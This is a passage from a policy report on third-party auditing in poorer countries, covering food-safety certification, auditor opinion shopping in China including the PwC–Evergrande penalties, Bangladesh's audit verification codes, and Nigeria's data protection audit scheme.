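Malawi is now considering its own version. At a workshop in Lilongwe on 5 November 2025, 34 people from industry and government worked out who should do what (APTECA, 2025). The Malawi Bureau of Standards would regulate, and a university laboratory would verify tests. The Malawi Grain Traders & Processors Association would handle third-party audits, market sampling and control of the logo. The association would be checking its own members, and it would lose members by being strict. The main protection against lax audits is the bureau's duty to verify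 the test data.

Workshop participants also said that Malawian firms struggle to get foreign currency for imported test kits, which expire quickly, and that some companies with a food safety plan cannot afford the tests it requires. AgriLife would provide reference material and proficiency tests free for the first year, and most of the companies said they were willing to pay for such services. Participants wanted companies' results published only as combined trends, so shoppers would have to trust the logo.

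Such a scheme is unlikely to save the regulator money. Herrman told Fannin that the Texas scheme had not cut regulatory costs, but that for the same spending it had raised the share of the most exposed crop covered by testing from 1 per cent to about 30 per cent.

### Using certificates to direct inspectors

Food regulators can also use existing private audits to decide where to send their inspectors. Large supermarkets require their suppliers to hire certification companies, which audit each plant against a private food safety standard. A regulator that knows which plants passed can visit them less often and send its inspectors elsewhere.

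In a hypothetical country, inspectors can make 1,000 visits a year to 500 food firms, or two each. If 200 firms hold a certificate and the regulator halves their visits, that frees 200 visits for the other 300 firms. If only 20 firms hold one, it frees 20 visits for the other 480, a change hardly anyone will notice.

The Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, had long advised governments to take firms' own assurance systems into account. In 2021 its commission adopted guidelines on how to assess and use private programmes. While Codex was drafting the guidelines, the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), which helps developing countries meet food safety rules, backed pilot projects in West Africa and Central America. Alongside the pilots, it surveyed 64 officials from food authorities in 47 countries and territories in 2020.

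Of the 64 officials, 24 said that their authority already used information from private programmes, and another 24 said that it was considering doing so. Most of the authorities that used it changed how often they inspected certified firms or how much each inspection covered. Three had stopped on-site inspection of such firms and reviewed only their management systems.

The survey also showed the obstacles the pilots faced. A regulator that relies on certificates needs a recognised national accreditation body and a register of certification companies. It also needs to know what those companies do, learn which firms failed and why, and make sure someone follows up the failures. Only seven of 58 respondents had all of this. Fewer than half received any information about firms from certification companies, and only half reported any consequence for a certification company whose assurances proved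 wrong. Officials' most common worries were extra costs for firms (33 respondents), the confidentiality of private audit reports (26) and capture or duplicated rules (24).

Confidentiality is the hardest of these obstacles to get around. A regulator needs the audit reports, not just a list of certified firms, to see which firms passed narrowly and which faults keep coming back. Certifiers have commercial reasons not to share the reports, and a firm may avoid certification if it expects its report to reach a government inspector.

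A wrong certificate also does more damage here than in an ordinary audit, because a lenient certifier leads the regulator to withdraw inspectors from a plant that needed them. Regulators should therefore keep making some surprise visits to certified firms. STDF describes private programmes as an addition to official control, not a replacement for it.

### How few African firms hold a certificate

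The consultancy Food Health Systems Advisory counted just over 2,700 food safety certificates in 12 African countries, according to *From Certification to Change* (allAfrica, 2025) by its managing partner, Vivian Maduekeh. South Africa held more than half of the certificates under FSSC, one of the main international standards. Egypt and Kenya came next, and most of the other countries had very few. Maduekeh blames high costs, a shortage of accredited auditors and weak support from institutions, all of which affect small firms most.

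According to Henson's *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, more than 100,000 food factories worldwide are certified. Henson traces private standards to strict public laws, such as a British reform of 1990 that let a retailer defend itself in court only if it could show that it had taken care over its suppliers' food. These laws created the demand for private audits. Supermarkets first sent their own inspectors, but found this expensive and agreed on shared standards that outside auditors could check.

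Where public regulation is weak, domestic demand for certification is missing. Henson finds that private standards in poorer countries occur mostly in export chains, because the pressure to adopt them comes from foreign buyers. Maduekeh points out that cassava flour for a local market has no such buyer. A regulator in Lagos or Nairobi would therefore find certificates mainly among the firms that already get the closest attention.

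Keeping a certificate is difficult too. According to Maduekeh, one in 25 of all certified firms had its certificate suspended after failing an unannounced audit. If auditors made surprise visits to only some of them, the failure rate among those they visited was higher.

A regulator also needs to know that a certificate is genuine. Kajilwa reports that in 2024 Kebs told millers to report when they closed, because someone else could otherwise sell flour under the closed company's name and still-active permit number. A public register helps to expose forged audit reports, but if it lists many closed firms, forgers can copy valid numbers from it.

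### Whether certified food is safer

Testing whether a certificate reflects a plant's safety requires another, better measure of the same plant. American meat plants have one, because federal inspectors visit them every production day and record each breach of the rules. *The role of third-party certification in food safety outcomes* (Wang, 2021) compared these records with the results of private audits under a standard called SQF. In its preliminary analysis, plants with better audit ratings generally had better safety practices, but the level of SQF certification a plant applied for did not indicate how safe it was.

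Other research that Wang reviews gives reasons for caution. Certified firms did better on tests for harmful bacteria, but that may be because careful firms are more likely to seek certificates. One study found that grades were higher where more certification companies competed for business. Another found that firms tended to choose certifiers that were nearby, familiar and known to be lenient. In Germany, results varied hugely between certifiers and between auditors. Wang also describes a Californian meat producer that had held top grades since 2013 when investigators linked its beef to a salmonella outbreak in 2019.

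Good private ratings carry some information, at least in the United States. But the federal meat inspectorate there has about 8,000 frontline staff for just over 6,000 plants. Because it already inspects every plant, it can compare private ratings with its own findings to learn which ones to trust. A country that wants certificates to make up for missing inspectors could do this only for a small sample of plants.

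### Two reports on one shrimp plant

On 3 November 2023, an auditor from the Swiss company SGS inspected Choice Canning's shrimp-processing plant in Amalapuram, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The auditor checked it against BRCGS, a leading private food safety standard, found seven minor faults and gave it an A, the same grade as the year before. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, reports that another SGS auditor visited the next morning and recorded "filth" and "slime" on machines and conveyor belts, flies where workers packed shrimp, and fungus on walls.

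The second report was for managers only. Choice Canning had hired SGS to look for problems every day, and its chief executive had asked the firm to keep the work "very confidential". The report became public because Joshua Farinella, a former manager at the plant, released dozens of them.

Some of the difference between the reports may be innocent. A plant can be cleaner on the day of a certification audit than on the next, and a daily inspector may look in places that a certification checklist doesn't cover. But fungus usually takes longer than a night to appear on a wall. Choice Canning's lawyers say the internal reports show a company going to extra lengths to raise its standards, and that it worked throughout to fix the faults. SGS says it followed the audit requirements and that "no certification reports are being shared with the client for internal use", but it did not explain the reports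 its auditors had written for the managers.

One audit firm held two contracts with the same plant, the kind of conflict of interest that Gujarat's rules for pollution auditors forbade. Its confidential report, from the day after the A grade, was more candid, perhaps because no buyer or regulator would see it. A supermarket that relied on the A grade had no right to see that report, which would have been far more useful to it.

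The plant's workers had even less protection. SGS says its audits did not cover living conditions, much as the garment audits at Rana Plaza did not cover the building's structure. Choice Canning says it maintains proper labour conditions. Broader audits might still have missed abuse, judging by figures from Elevate, a firm that audits working conditions. More than a quarter of the Indian workers who answered its survey said they had been sexually harassed, while fewer than 1 per cent of its audits in India found inhumane treatment of any kind.

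## Company accounts in China and Bangladesh

Audit reports on food plants mostly stay private, so outsiders can rarely tell when a plant has dropped a strict auditor for a lenient one. Listed companies publish their auditor's name and verdict every year. Chinese companies also disclose which partners at the audit firm led the audit, which makes China an unusually good place to study auditor shopping. Bangladesh had a cruder problem, with thousands of companies filing accounts that no accountant seems to have audited.

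### What an audit opinion is

At the end of each financial year, a company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them and gives an opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor accepts that the accounts give a fair picture of the company. Any other opinion is called a modified opinion. The auditor may accept the accounts except for one item (a qualified opinion), reject them altogether, or decline to give a view because there was too little evidence.

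Chinese auditors can modify their opinion on a company's accounts if they doubt the company will survive or if it has broken an accounting or disclosure rule. *When auditors say “no”, does the market listen?* reports that modified opinions in China help predict a company's future financial performance. Managers therefore have good reason to avoid one, and the law generally lets them change auditors.

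### How researchers detect shopping

A simple comparison of companies that changed auditor with those that did not is misleading, because companies in trouble fall out with their auditors more often and also deserve more modified opinions. Companies that have just changed auditor may therefore receive more modified opinions than the rest, even if they all moved to more lenient firms.

Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, worked out a way round this in 2000. He estimated the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about its auditor. The calculation starts with a model of how likely a modified opinion is:

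P(modified opinion) = F(α + β*X* + *S*(γ + δ*X*))

*X* is what is known about the company, such as its profits, its debts and last year's audit opinion. *S* is 1 if the company changed auditor and 0 if not. *F* turns the sum into a probability. γ and δ measure how much a change of auditor alters the odds for companies in different states of financial health.

The model then gives two predictions for every company, P₁ if it changes auditor and P₀ if it does not. The difference is

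*D* = P₁ − P₀

If *D* is negative, a new auditor would probably be more lenient. Researchers then test whether companies with a lower *D* change auditors more often. If so, companies are shopping for lenient auditors.

In an invented example, company A has a 40 per cent chance of a modified opinion if it keeps its present auditor and 25 per cent if it moves to a new one, so *D* is −15 points. Company B has a 10 per cent chance if it stays and 12 per cent if it moves. A has more to gain from moving, but even after moving it is more likely than B to receive a modified opinion, which is why the simple comparison fails.

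Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied this method to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of the dismissals. Those dismissals also came later in the reporting period than the others, as one would expect if managers waited to learn what the auditor would write. So shopping happens even in a rich country with strong courts.

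The method can give wrong results if the model leaves out something important. For example, a new chief executive might clean up the accounts and hire a new auditor in the same year, and the better opinion would then appear in the model as an effect of changing auditors. A more favorable opinion may also be correct, since the old auditor may have been too harsh.

### Strict auditors lost clients

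China issued new auditing standards in 1995 to make its stock markets more credible. *The impact of improved auditor independence on audit market concentration in China* (DeFond, Wong and Li, 1999) found that modified opinions became nine times as frequent. But the large audit firms, which were the most likely to issue them, then lost market share. DeFond and colleagues called this a "flight from audit quality" and concluded that regulation alone was not enough to make auditors independent.

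Companies can undo a reform by moving from strict auditors to lenient ones. In a hypothetical market, a strict firm and a lenient firm each have 100 clients, 20 of them with defective accounts. The strict firm modifies all 20 opinions and the lenient firm modifies five. If 12 of the 20 companies the strict firm criticised move to the lenient firm, the strict firm will modify eight opinions the next year. The lenient firm will then have 32 clients with defective accounts and, if it still catches a quarter of them, will also modify eight opinions. Investors will get 16 warnings instead of 25, although no company's accounts have improved.

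The fall in market share does not prove that clients were shopping for lenient auditors. If newly listed companies mostly hired small auditors, the large firms' share would have fallen even if no client had left them. Still, the new standards required auditors to be stricter but left clients free to replace them, so some clients could be expected to leave.

### Same firm, different partner

A company can also shop for a favorable audit opinion without changing firms, by pressing its current firm to replace the engagement partner, the accountant who runs the audit. Investors who watch for a change of auditor won't notice, because the same firm's name is on the report.

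Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, applied Lennox's method to changes of audit partner in China and found that companies succeeded in opinion shopping. An earlier conference summary of the study adds that stricter partners were more likely to be replaced by less strict ones. The replaced partners were more often the junior ones who run the audit than the senior ones who review it. The amount of shopping also varied with the size of the audit firm, the intensity of regulation and the client's importance to the firm.

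The audit firm has a motive to cooperate, since replacing one partner is cheaper than losing the client. Even if a reform takes the choice of auditor away from the audited party, as Gujarat's did, a client could still press its assigned firm for a friendlier partner. To prevent that, the regulator would have to assign the partner too, or at least approve any replacement.

### Local governments and local auditors

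Many of China's listed companies belong to local governments. *A political-economic analysis of auditor reporting and auditor switches* (Chan, Lin and Mo, 2006) compared local auditors with auditors from elsewhere, using stock-market data for 1996 to 2002. Local auditors depend more on local clients for their income and face more pressure from local officials. They tended to report favourably on companies that the local government owned.

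Some of these companies received a qualified opinion from a non-local auditor and then hired a local one. Chan, Lin and Mo found that companies could get a more favorable opinion this way, contrary to some earlier research. The local government benefited because it owned the companies, and it also had influence over the local auditors.

Chan, Lin and Wong (2010) later updated the study and compared regions in *The impact of government ownership and institutions on the reporting behavior*. Where institutions were weak, local auditors were more likely than outside auditors to give clean opinions to companies that local governments controlled. This is a problem for any plan to make up for a weak state with local auditors, because the state's weakness is part of what makes them lenient. An outside auditor would help, as long as the company could not replace it the following year.

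### Cutting the ties

Until the late 1990s, auditors had even closer ties to the state, because government bodies had founded and owned China's accounting firms. The government began separating the firms from these bodies in 1997 and finished by the end of 1999.

Yang and colleagues (2001), in *Auditor government associations and auditor independence in China*, found that both the number and the share of non-standard audit opinions rose sharply after 1997. They considered other explanations and credited the separation of audit firms from government, arguing that firms without a government owner face more market risk and so behave more independently. This is plausible, but the new auditing standards had arrived only shortly before, and DeFond and colleagues credited those with a similar rise. Because the two reforms came so close together, it is hard to say how much each one did.

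The accounting firms also kept their clients after separation. A firm the city no longer owned could still earn much of its income from companies the city did own, and the 2010 study suggests that this influenced many firms' behavior.

Tougher enforcement may have done more. In *Client importance, institutional improvements and audit quality* (2010), Chen, Sun and Wu studied how much each client mattered to individual auditors. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions on their important clients. This favouritism stopped after China tightened its laws and regulation from 2001. The researchers conclude that auditors began to give the cost of a compromised audit more weight than the income from a big client. In the terms of the false-pass condition, *L* had risen enough to outweigh *b*.

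### Rotation and price

Regulators often limit how long auditors can stay with a client to keep them from growing too close. Firth, Rui and Wu tested several kinds of rotation in *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?* (2012), measuring quality by the chance of a modified opinion.

| Type of rotation | Effect on the chance of a modified opinion |
|---|---|
| Partner, compulsory | Higher, but only in less developed regions |
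| Partner, voluntary | None |
| Audit firm, compulsory | None |
| Audit firm, voluntary | Higher, but the evidence is much weaker |

Compulsory partner rotation therefore seems to help most where other controls are poor. A new partner has no friendship with the managers and no past opinions to defend. Rotating partners is also cheap, because the new partner can use the firm's existing files. The result for compulsory firm rotation is discouraging, and it fits Gujarat's experience, where a three-year limit on each audit firm did not prevent widespread false passes.

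Troubled companies may change auditors more often, which would explain why the last row doesn't show the fall in modified opinions that opinion shopping should produce after voluntary changes of firm. Lennox's method was designed to overcome this difficulty.

In 2010, China's government also set a minimum fee for audits. A company can still choose the most lenient audit firm at the permitted price, as Turkish building owners could until 2019.

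A 2023 rule told state-owned and listed companies to be "extremely cautious" about hiring auditors that regulators had recently fined (Insurance Journal, 2024). This rewards strict auditors, since lenient firms that get caught will lose business to them. The rule's first big test came within about a year and involved one of the world's best-known audit firms.

### PwC and Evergrande

China Evergrande Group was one of China's largest property developers until it collapsed under its debts. It had inflated its revenue by 213.9 billion yuan in 2019 and 350.2 billion in 2020 by recording sales too early, according to Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026). Its auditor was PwC, one of the Big Four accounting networks. PwC Hong Kong signed the group's accounts, and PwC's mainland firm, PwC Zhong Tian, audited Hengda Real Estate, Evergrande's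 main mainland subsidiary.

Both firms gave clean opinions. AFRC (2026), Hong Kong's audit regulator, found that the auditors had seen on site visits that properties were still under construction, but accepted company records listing them as finished. The auditors let managers swap out sites they did not want inspected, and even asked them to choose the sites for testing. They also helped managers prepare the financial statements, and so were checking their own work. Mainland regulators found that 88 per cent of PwC Zhong Tian's site observation records were untrue, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

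More than 80 per cent of the engagement partner's revenue came from Evergrande. His office judged partners heavily on client relationships and revenue, and much less on audit quality. Nobody senior had assessed how much he depended on one client. One reason to expect large auditors to be stricter is that a large firm can withstand losing almost any client, but this partner would have lost most of his business if he had lost Evergrande.

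An unannounced back-check would probably have caught the fraud, because an inspector needs no special training to see that a tower is unfinished. Instead, regulators punished the audit firm more than three years after it audited the 2020 accounts, when Evergrande had already failed.

### What the penalties achieved

On 13 September 2024, China's finance ministry and securities regulator announced penalties against the audit firm PwC Zhongtian. *PricewaterhouseCoopers Zhongtian Faces Heavy Fines and Multiple Impacts* (Wang and Cheng, 2024) reports that the regulators punished 11 accountants, four of whom lost their licences, and closed the firm's Guangzhou branch. CNN (2024) breaks down the fines. Hong Kong's regulators followed in April 2026.

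| Authority | Penalty or payment |
|---|---|
| Finance ministry, 2024 | 116 million yuan fine and a six-month suspension of business |
| Securities regulator, 2024 | 297 million yuan fine, and 27.7 million yuan of revenue confiscated |
| AFRC, 2026 | HK$300 million fine on PwC Hong Kong, HK$5 million on each of two former partners, and six months without new listed or other public-interest clients |
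| Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission, 2026 | HK$1 billion for small shareholders, in a settlement without admission of liability |

The two mainland penalties total about 441 million yuan, a record at the time and 16 times the revenue that the securities regulator confiscated. If that revenue, 27.7 million yuan, was the firm's gain from leniency and the penalties were its loss, a false pass would still have been profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure was below about 6 per cent. This estimate is rough because costs reduced the firm's gain, while keeping Evergrande happy also protected future fees.

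Lost business hurt PwC more than the fines did. Caixin reports that PwC Zhong Tian went from 107 clients listed on the mainland to fewer than 30. Its revenue fell by more than 1 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, and PwC's staff in China fell from over 20,000 to about 13,000. Adding one year of that lost revenue to the fines lowers the break-even chance of exposure to about 2 per cent.

Chinese companies moved away from strict auditors in the 1990s, but this time they were leaving PwC, which had been exposed as lenient. The state had a large role in the departures. Chinese rules bar PwC from working for state firms until about March 2028, and the clients that stayed are mostly private or foreign-backed. Because the state owns many of the companies that buy audits, it can ruin an auditor by telling those companies to go elsewhere. A government with few inspectors may have some of the same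 power if it buys a lot of what auditors certify.

PwC's six-month suspension was less effective than it sounds. According to Wang and Cheng, PwC used its Singapore firm as a temporary bridge to keep multinational clients during that time. A team of 200 people who audited investment funds left for a Chinese rival. This helped the clients, who still needed auditors, but it means that banning a firm does little to the people in it unless regulators pursue them too. Regulators did pursue individuals in this case, and mainland authorities have also opened criminal investigations into the engagement partners.

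It is less clear whether the penalties made other auditors stricter. The change after 2001 suggests that Chinese auditors respond when they face harsher consequences for passing false accounts. But Evergrande's auditors signed its accounts nearly two decades into that tougher regime.

### Who gets the money

Fines go to the state, not to the shareholders who trusted the accounts. Hong Kong's settlement is an attempt to compensate those shareholders. Michael Duignan, the commission's head of enforcement, said in September 2026 that the commission could have sought compensation through a tribunal or the courts, but that this would have been long and uncertain, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *香港证监会就恒大审计问题与普华永道达成和解* (李, 2026).

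Evergrande's liquidators, who are trying to recover money for its creditors, asked the High Court in June to cancel the settlement. They argue that it lets shareholders be paid before creditors, who normally come first when a company fails. Duignan replied that the money belongs to PwC and was never part of Evergrande's assets. At the time of his speech, he expected a judgment around the end of October.

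The liquidators are also suing PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms for about 57.9 billion yuan. In August 2026 a judge refused to release PwC International, the network's central body, from the lawsuits (China Economic Review, *PwC to face trial relating to Evergrande collapse*, 2026). He said it "did owe a duty of care" to Evergrande, after the liquidators' lawyers pointed to its power over member firms. If the claim succeeds, global networks will have a strong reason to police their local firms, which would help countries whose regulators cannot do so. The Rana Plaza workers had a much weaker case in the Canadian courts because they had never been the auditor's client.

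But there is a limit to how much an auditor can lose. The claim is about ten times PwC Zhong Tian's revenue for 2024. Audit partnerships share out their profits and keep little cash, and Caixin reports that PwC Hong Kong's insurance might cover only tens of millions of Hong Kong dollars. Once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt a firm, making it larger adds no deterrence, and a smaller penalty can bankrupt a small auditor.

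### Audits that never took place

In Bangladesh, many companies filed tax returns without having their accounts audited. Companies must send accounts certified by a chartered accountant to the tax authority, the National Board of Revenue (NBR). In late 2020, about 35,000 companies regularly filed returns, but members of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Bangladesh (ICAB) were signing only about 16,000 audits a year, according to The Daily Star's *NBR after fake audits*. So at least 19,000 returns a year must have come with forged audit reports or none.

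Companies also kept separate accounts, showing high profits to banks to get loans and low profits to the tax authority to avoid tax, according to The Business Standard's *Fake audits no more*. Neither the banks nor the tax authority could easily tell that the other had seen different figures.

As a remedy, ICAB and the tax authority launched the Document Verification System in November 2020. After finishing an audit, an accountant enters its details in ICAB's online system, which generates a unique code. The accountant puts the code on the report, and a tax official can type it into a web portal to check whether an accountant really signed the accounts. In 2021, the central bank asked banks and other lenders to use the system too.

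The code is harder to misuse than the permit numbers on Kenyan maize flour, which someone can copy from a mill that has closed. Each code belongs to one company's accounts, so an official who compares the names will catch a forger who has copied it. The system also allows only one audited set of accounts per company, so a bank and a tax office should find the same set when they look it up.

| Measure | Number |
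|---|---|
| Registered companies, 2020 | over 180,000 |
| Companies with a taxpayer number, 2020 | 78,000 |
| Companies regularly filing tax returns, 2020 | about 35,000 |
| Audits signed in a year before the system | 16,000 to 19,000 |
| Audits signed in the system's first year | nearly 37,000 |
| Audits with a code, 2021–22 | 38,316 |

The Business Post's *Days of making fake audit reports are now over* (2022) is the source for the figure of 19,000 and the first-year total. Genuine audits roughly doubled within a year and for the first time matched the number of tax returns filed in 2020. Even if returns also grew, the most basic forgery must have become much rarer. The Daily Star later reported 29,000 codes for the following year, when ICAB was still issuing more because the filing deadline had moved.

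The system succeeded without the tax authority needing any new inspectors. ICAB had a strong incentive to run it well because its members lost a fee on each forged audit.

### What a register cannot detect

The speed of the increase is also a reason for concern. ICAB had just over 2,200 members around that time, some of whom presumably did no auditing. Members signed fewer than nine audits each on average before the system, and about 17 a year later. Some of the increase may be audits that accountants had always signed but never reported to ICAB. But if the audits were new, the same small profession roughly doubled its output in a year, and it is hard to believe that all of them were thorough.

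An accountant can still obtain a valid code if they sign without opening the books, or if they find a serious problem and agree to overlook it. PwC's opinions on Evergrande would have passed such a check, since the firm was real and its partners held licences.

The code may not even guarantee the figures. The tax authority told its officials to check details such as the certification date, the code and the name of the director who signed, according to The Financial Express' *NBR enforces deterrent*. If officials check only these details, a company could put a genuine code on accounts that show a lower profit than the auditor entered. To catch this, officials would have to compare the two figures. The tax authority's chairman seems to have seen this need at the launch, when he said the system might later include more financial information, according to The Daily Star.

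The system also misses companies that file nothing. In 2021–22, ICAB's codes covered about one audit for every five registered companies. Some of the others may have been dormant, but the system cannot show whether a company that files nothing is dormant or avoiding an audit.

The register records who audits whom, so ICAB or the tax authority could also use it to find accountants with impossible workloads. An accountant who registers 600 audits a year is signing more than two every working day. If the register also recorded the type of opinion, officials could list every company that changed auditor after a modified opinion. ICAB has less to gain from this work than from catching forgers, because it would be exposing its own members. The tax authority or the Financial Reporting Council, a government regulator of accounting, would be better placed to do it.

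## Data protection audits in Nigeria

In Nigeria, licensed private firms audit how banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and other organisations handle personal data, and file the results with a regulator through an online portal. The idea is similar to Bangladesh's online system, which lets tax officials check that a real accountant signed a company's accounts. Few audit schemes in developing economies are closer to AI auditing, because Nigeria's auditors examine digital systems that the regulator could not check one by one.

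### How the scheme began

The scheme dates from 2019, when the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation. According to KPMG's *Data Protection Audit for 2020 Financial Year* (2021), an organisation that handled the data of more than 2,000 people in a year had to get an independent audit and file the report by 15 March. Only a licensed Data Protection Compliance Organisation could do the audit. An organisation that missed the deadline risked a fine of up to 2 per cent of its gross revenue for the previous year.

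AELEX's *Data Protection in Nigeria* (2020) explains that law firms, accountancy firms, consultancies and IT companies could apply for a licence. Each audited party hired its own auditor. In the preface to its *Implementation Framework for the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR) 2019*, NITDA called the arrangement a "public-private partnership" and wrote that the audit reports gave it a good view of how the country managed its information systems.

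A specialised bureau took over data protection in February 2022, and the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 turned it into the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria’s New Data Protection Act, Explained* reports that Nigeria needed the Act partly to roll out its national digital identity programme. The Act kept the private auditors. It lets the commission license experts to monitor, audit and report on compliance, according to KPMG's *President Signs the Nigerian Data Protection Bill 2023 into Law* (2023). In March 2025 the commission issued a detailed directive to replace the 2019 regulation, and the directive came into force that September.

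### Who files and what it costs

NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025) sorts organisations "of major importance" into three tiers. Amounts are in naira (₦).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Registration fee | Fee for the yearly audit return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | Commercial banks, telecoms companies, insurers, oil companies, and others handling over 5,000 people's data in six months | ₦250,000, once | ₦500,000 to ₦1 million |
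| Extra-high | Government ministries and agencies, universities, larger hospitals, microfinance banks, and others handling over 1,000 people's data | ₦100,000, once | ₦100,000 to ₦250,000 |
| Ordinary-high | Schools, primary health centres, small hotels, and others handling over 200 people's data | ₦10,000 a year | No return |

Organisations in the top two tiers must file by 31 March each year, through a licensed firm unless the commission approves another route. They pay the filing fee to the commission and a separate fee to the firm. The penalty for filing late is half the filing fee, so at most ₦500,000.

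### What the return asks

The return's five parts cover governance, data security, risk assessment, transfers abroad and contractors. Most of it is yes-or-no questions and checklists. The auditor records, for example, whether staff can enter the server room without permission, whether every computer has access controls, and how many complaints and data breaches the organisation has had. Data security gets a grade from "poor" to "industry grade".

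Some of this design is sensible. Many statements come in opposing pairs, so an organisation with no disaster recovery plan has to admit it or leave both boxes blank. The part on data protection principles covers practice observed during the audit as well as written policy. Advocaat Law Practice's *What You Should Know About the New Data Protection Compliance Audit Regime* describes the new requirements as more detailed than the old ones.

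But few of the answers need evidence attached, and one of the statements an organisation can tick is that it complies with the Act. A careless firm could probably complete much of the form over the phone. The directive also leaves the organisation to identify its own risks and decide how, and how often, to audit each one, unless the commission instructs otherwise.

Organisations that use AI on personal data must also document the technical limits they have set and submit an impact assessment that considers harmful outcomes and vulnerable groups. Under the directive, they should consider trying the system in a low-risk setting first, and should scrap it if they cannot reduce the privacy risk. These rules give Nigeria's data auditors a first, limited role in AI. Firms whose expertise is legal may find this work difficult, and the standard return has no question about how often automated decisions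 are wrong.

### Returns and registrations

NDPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures. The commission counts returns by cycle, and the table lists each cycle under the year it ended.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms | 138 | 163 | 246 | 306 |
| Audit returns | – | 3,451 | 4,691 | 3,327 |
| Registered organisations | – | – | 36,052 | 38,661 |
| Verified data protection officers | 1,928 | 1,955 | 2,888 | 7,000 |
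| Investigations | 117 | 177 | 213 | 146 |
| Compliance revenue | ₦94.4m | ₦325m | ₦1.5bn | ₦4.99bn |

The number of licensed firms has more than doubled, but returns fell by 29 per cent in the latest cycle. The average firm filed about 11 returns, down from 19 a year earlier.

Returns in that cycle equalled 8.6 per cent of registered organisations, but this understates compliance because the lowest tier doesn't have to file. If a quarter of registered organisations belonged to the top two tiers, about a third of those obliged to file did so. If half did, the rate was 17 per cent. Every organisation obliged to file would have done so only if the top two tiers made up less than a tenth of the register, which seems unlikely because an organisation enters them by handling 1,000 people's data in six months. Counting organisations that never registered would lower the rate further.

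Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, gives a lower total of 8,155 returns to date. That is almost exactly the sum of the first two cycles, so it probably leaves out the third.

A breakdown by sector covers 2,224 returns, and NDPC does not explain why this is fewer than 3,327. Finance accounts for 897 and technology for 385. The public sector filed 42, although every government ministry, department and agency must file, and President Bola Tinubu told them all in 2025 to comply with the Act.

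The annual report does not give the commission's staff count, so readers cannot calculate from it how many returns each official would have to read.

### Notices to 1,368 organisations

In August 2025 the commission sent compliance notices to 1,368 organisations. Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations Into Noncompliance With Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025) counts 795 financial institutions, 392 insurance brokers, 136 gaming companies, 35 insurance companies and 10 pension companies. The organisations had 21 days to respond, according to ALN's *NDPC Commences Sector by Sector Investigation on Companies* (2025). Each had to prove that it had filed its 2024 return and appointed a data protection officer, the person responsible for its compliance. allAfrica's *Nigeria Targets 1,368 Firms in Landmark Data Protection Crackdown* adds that they had to show their technical safeguards.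 Babatunde Bamigboye, the commission's head of enforcement, warned of enforcement orders, fines and criminal prosecution.

This is an efficient use of a small staff, because officials can find missing returns by comparing two lists, without visiting anyone. The notices also give a rough idea of how common non-filing was. If every organisation that had not filed received a notice, and no others did, then just over half of financial institutions had filed, but only about a quarter of insurance firms and brokers. Some recipients may have filed already, and some non-filers may have received no notice, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

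NDPC's annual report does not say how many of the 1,368 replied or what happened to those that didn't. The commission describes its approach to enforcement as "restorative rather than punitive" and can issue warnings or charge remedial fees instead of imposing penalties. Vanguard reports that the commission had concluded 246 investigations, of which 11 led to significant enforcement action.

Leniency makes sense while a law is new and many organisations have never heard of it, but the automatic penalty is too small to give companies much reason to file. Suppose a large company would pay ₦1 million to file and a hypothetical ₦2 million to its auditor. Filing on time would cost it ₦3 million, while filing nothing and getting caught would cost it the same ₦3 million plus the ₦500,000 penalty. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 86 per cent.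 Only the heavier sanctions that Bamigboye threatened can change that, and only if companies believe the commission will use them.

The commission has since also relaxed the deadline. On 1 April 2026, the day after returns were due, it gave organisations until 30 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission postponed deadline for 2025 compliance audit returns* (2026). The extension may have been justified because this was the first filing season under the new directive, but organisations that had paid to finish on time gained nothing by doing so.

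### Advising and auditing the same client

Licensed firms sell much more than audits. In *Are You GAID 2025 Ready*, the law firm Banwo & Ighodalo offers to appoint and train a client's data protection officer, train its staff, carry out its impact assessments, advise on consent and data transfers abroad, and prepare and file its audit return.

In a hypothetical case, a lending company asks its law firm whether its app may collect the contact lists on borrowers' phones. The firm advises that it may, because the company has a "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using data without consent. The next March, the same firm audits the company and must report whether the company has a legal ground for collecting contacts. If the firm reported that it had none, it would contradict its own advice.

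The directive seems to be written on the assumption that licensed firms will audit organisations they have also advised. In the audit return, an organisation states whether it sought guidance on its legal grounds and whether the licensed firm provided it. An organisation may also hire an outside data protection officer, who writes a report every six months that the licensed firm then verifies. If the firm trained or supplied that officer, it is checking work for which it is partly responsible. Gujarat's rules forbade this kind of overlap, but the directive's rules on audit returns do not. Any ban would belong in the commission's separate code of conduct for licensed firms.

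Nobody has published how many clients buy both advice and an audit from the same firm, but the commission's figures suggest that advice matters more to the industry. The data protection sector's cumulative revenue rose by ₦13.5 billion in 2025, compared with ₦5.8 billion in 2024, while the number of audit returns fell. Unless audits became far more expensive, most of the growth came from other services. An auditor that hopes to sell those services could lose more than the audit fee by writing a harsh report, because the client can move to any of 300 other firms.

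There is a decent argument for letting one firm both advise and audit a client. A hospital that has never written a privacy policy needs someone to write one, and an auditor who has just found the gap is well placed to do it. When Nigeria had few experts, a ban could have left many organisations without help. That argument is weaker now that there are 306 firms averaging 11 returns each. The commission could let firms offer both services but bar them from auditing any client they had advised in the past year or two.

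### A regulator that earns from filings

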